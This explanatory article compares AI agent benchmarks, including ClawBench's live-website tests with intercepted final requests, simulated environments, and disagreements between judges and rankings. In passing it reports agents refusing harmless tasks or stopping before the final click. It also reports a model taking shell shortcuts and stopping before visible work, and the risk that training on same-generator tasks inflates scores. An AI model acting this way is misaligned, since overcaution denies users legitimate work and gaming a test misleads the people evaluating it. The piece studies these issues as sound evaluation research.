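ClawBench tests agents on live websites without placing real orders. For each of the 153 tasks, a person first completes the errand and identifies the web request that would make it final. If the task is to book a haircut, the agent opens the salon's website, picks a time, fills in the form and clicks "Confirm". The browser then tries to send the salon a request containing the name, date and time. The test software recognises this request by its address and type. It saves a copy of the contents so the judge can check whether the details were right, and blocks the request so the salon never receives the booking.

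Zhang and colleagues report that the software blocked the final request in all 153 human runs and never blocked ordinary browsing. An agent could still do harm in other ways, such as by sending a message through a support chat.

These are the results for eight models, all well behind the current frontier:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
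| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

Sonnet 4.6 solved 68.3% of general errands in all three attempts on Claw-Eval, which uses imitation services and files, and GPT-5.4 solved 60.2%. On live websites, Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% in one attempt, which should be an easier standard. The tasks differ, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of using live sites. Still, the eight-point gap on Claw-Eval was a poor guide to results on live websites, where Sonnet 4.6 completed about five times as many tasks as GPT-5.4.

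Some of the failures have little to do with the agents' judgment. Websites often blocked the agents as bots or demanded verification. Agents also refused some harmless tasks because the tasks had real consequences, or stopped before the final click. ClawBench starts each run in a browser with no history, which websites may be more likely to flag than one its owner has used for years. A person's own assistant might therefore get past some of these obstacles.

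The grading of the weaker runs is also doubtful. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the top-scoring model, but a human reviewer gave Sonnet almost the same score as the judge did, 34.6%, and agreed with the judge on 93.5% of its runs. For GPT-5.4, the published percentages imply that the judge passed 10 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they didn't agree on a single success. GPT-5.4's score is low by either count, but the individual verdicts seem nearly worthless.

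### What each kind of environment leaves out

ClawBench has to exclude tasks with several irreversible steps so that it can block the final step safely. Cancelling Michael's Jamaica trip would require separate requests to the airline, the hotel and the taxi company, so it couldn't be in the test. ClawBench also excludes sites that require a code sent to a phone or a government ID, and payments that it can't intercept safely. Because the blocked request never reaches the site, the agent can't read the confirmation or deal with a declined card.

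Claw-Anything can include many linked services and months of history, but its designers acknowledge that many of the services are controllable imitations. In their published example, looking up a support ticket runs a few lines of code that search a list and return the matching ticket or an error message, with no login, pop-up or bot check.

Imitation services can also be harder to use than the real ones, so scores on them are not always too high. The mail search in Claw-Anything matches only words in the subject line or sender's name, and by default it covers only the last seven days. Gmail also searches the text of messages. If Abdullah's supplier mentioned the broken mixing plant only in the body of an email titled "Thursday", a search for "plant" would find it in Gmail but not in the imitation.

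Neither ClawBench, which uses real websites, nor Claw-Anything, which supplies a lot of simulated personal history, offers both. Researchers could provide part of this combination by creating real email and calendar accounts for an invented person, filling them with the simulated records, and limiting outgoing messages to addresses the researchers control. Running the same errands in the real accounts and the simulation would then show how much the simulation changes the score.

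### Practice on tasks from the same generator

Qwen3.5-27B's score on *Claw-Anything* rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, close to GPT-5.5's, after the model was trained on runs from the benchmark designers' own simulated environments. A score may therefore depend on features of one particular test.

The model may have learned general habits, such as reading the log, comparing sources and seeing the task through. It improved across task types, with its pass rate rising from 10.0% to 38.4% on the command-line tasks and from 9.3% to 18.7% on those that also use a phone. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 2.0% to 15.5%.

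The same program generated the training environments and the test. The paper describes separate personas for the two but doesn't mention separate task templates. In the "Hidden information conflict" template, for example, the calendar is always misleading. A model could learn to distrust the calendar whenever it sees a conflict, which would raise its score on the test but could cause errors in a normal week, when the calendar is usually right. It could also learn the tool names, the log format and the kinds of answer the checkers accept.

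*Claw-Anything* doesn't name the model that produced the successful runs. If it was a stronger model, part of the gain could come from copying that model's way of working. The gain would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of the environments' value.

Testing the trained model on other benchmarks would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports results only on Claw-Anything's tasks. Claw-Eval would be a useful first check because its grading is similar and its tasks come from elsewhere. ShellBench would be a harder check, since people wrote its workspaces. If the trained model beat the original by a wide margin on both, general skill would be the better explanation. Keeping a few templates out of the training data would also help. Without such tests, the trained model's near tie with GPT-5.5 isn't good evidence that the two would be equally useful to a real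 person.

### When benchmarks rank the same models differently

Model rankings also differ between benchmarks, another sign that scores depend on the test. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 2.7 points on Claw-Anything but trails the older Opus 4.6 by 26 points on MyPCBench.

The first lead is only 16 more successes in 600 attempts, almost all of them on the 50 tasks that involve a phone screen. *Claw-Anything* also found that Opus 4.7 was more likely than Qwen3.6-27B to ask for too much clarification or get stuck in loops. The paper describes no simulated user who could answer, so an agent may have failed a task by asking a question that a real person would have answered in seconds.

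The second gap is large, but half of it may be temporary, because the gap is only 13 points on the July leaderboard that Yutori copied. Differences in the pass rules probably explain some of the rest. In MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 took 52% of its actions through the shell, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6, and it often stopped before doing the visible work. An agent that takes such shortcuts can fail several criteria in MyPCBench but still pass in Claw-Anything, which requires only the right outcome.

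Bias toward the judge's own model family is a less likely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Claw-Anything, where GPT-5.5 came first, and a Gemini model graded MyPCBench, where the Claude models did best.

Results for newer models differ even more between benchmarks. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 39.7%. On the original requests in PersonaCUABench, the same three models met 67.5%, 67.8% and 69.6% of the requirements, and Astra cost about twelve times as much per run as DeepSeek. Partial credit on PersonaCUABench's research tasks narrows the gaps between models, and each task had only one run per model. Its agents worked in a browser that showed them only the text of each page, whereas ShellBench's tasks mostly involve a folder of files.
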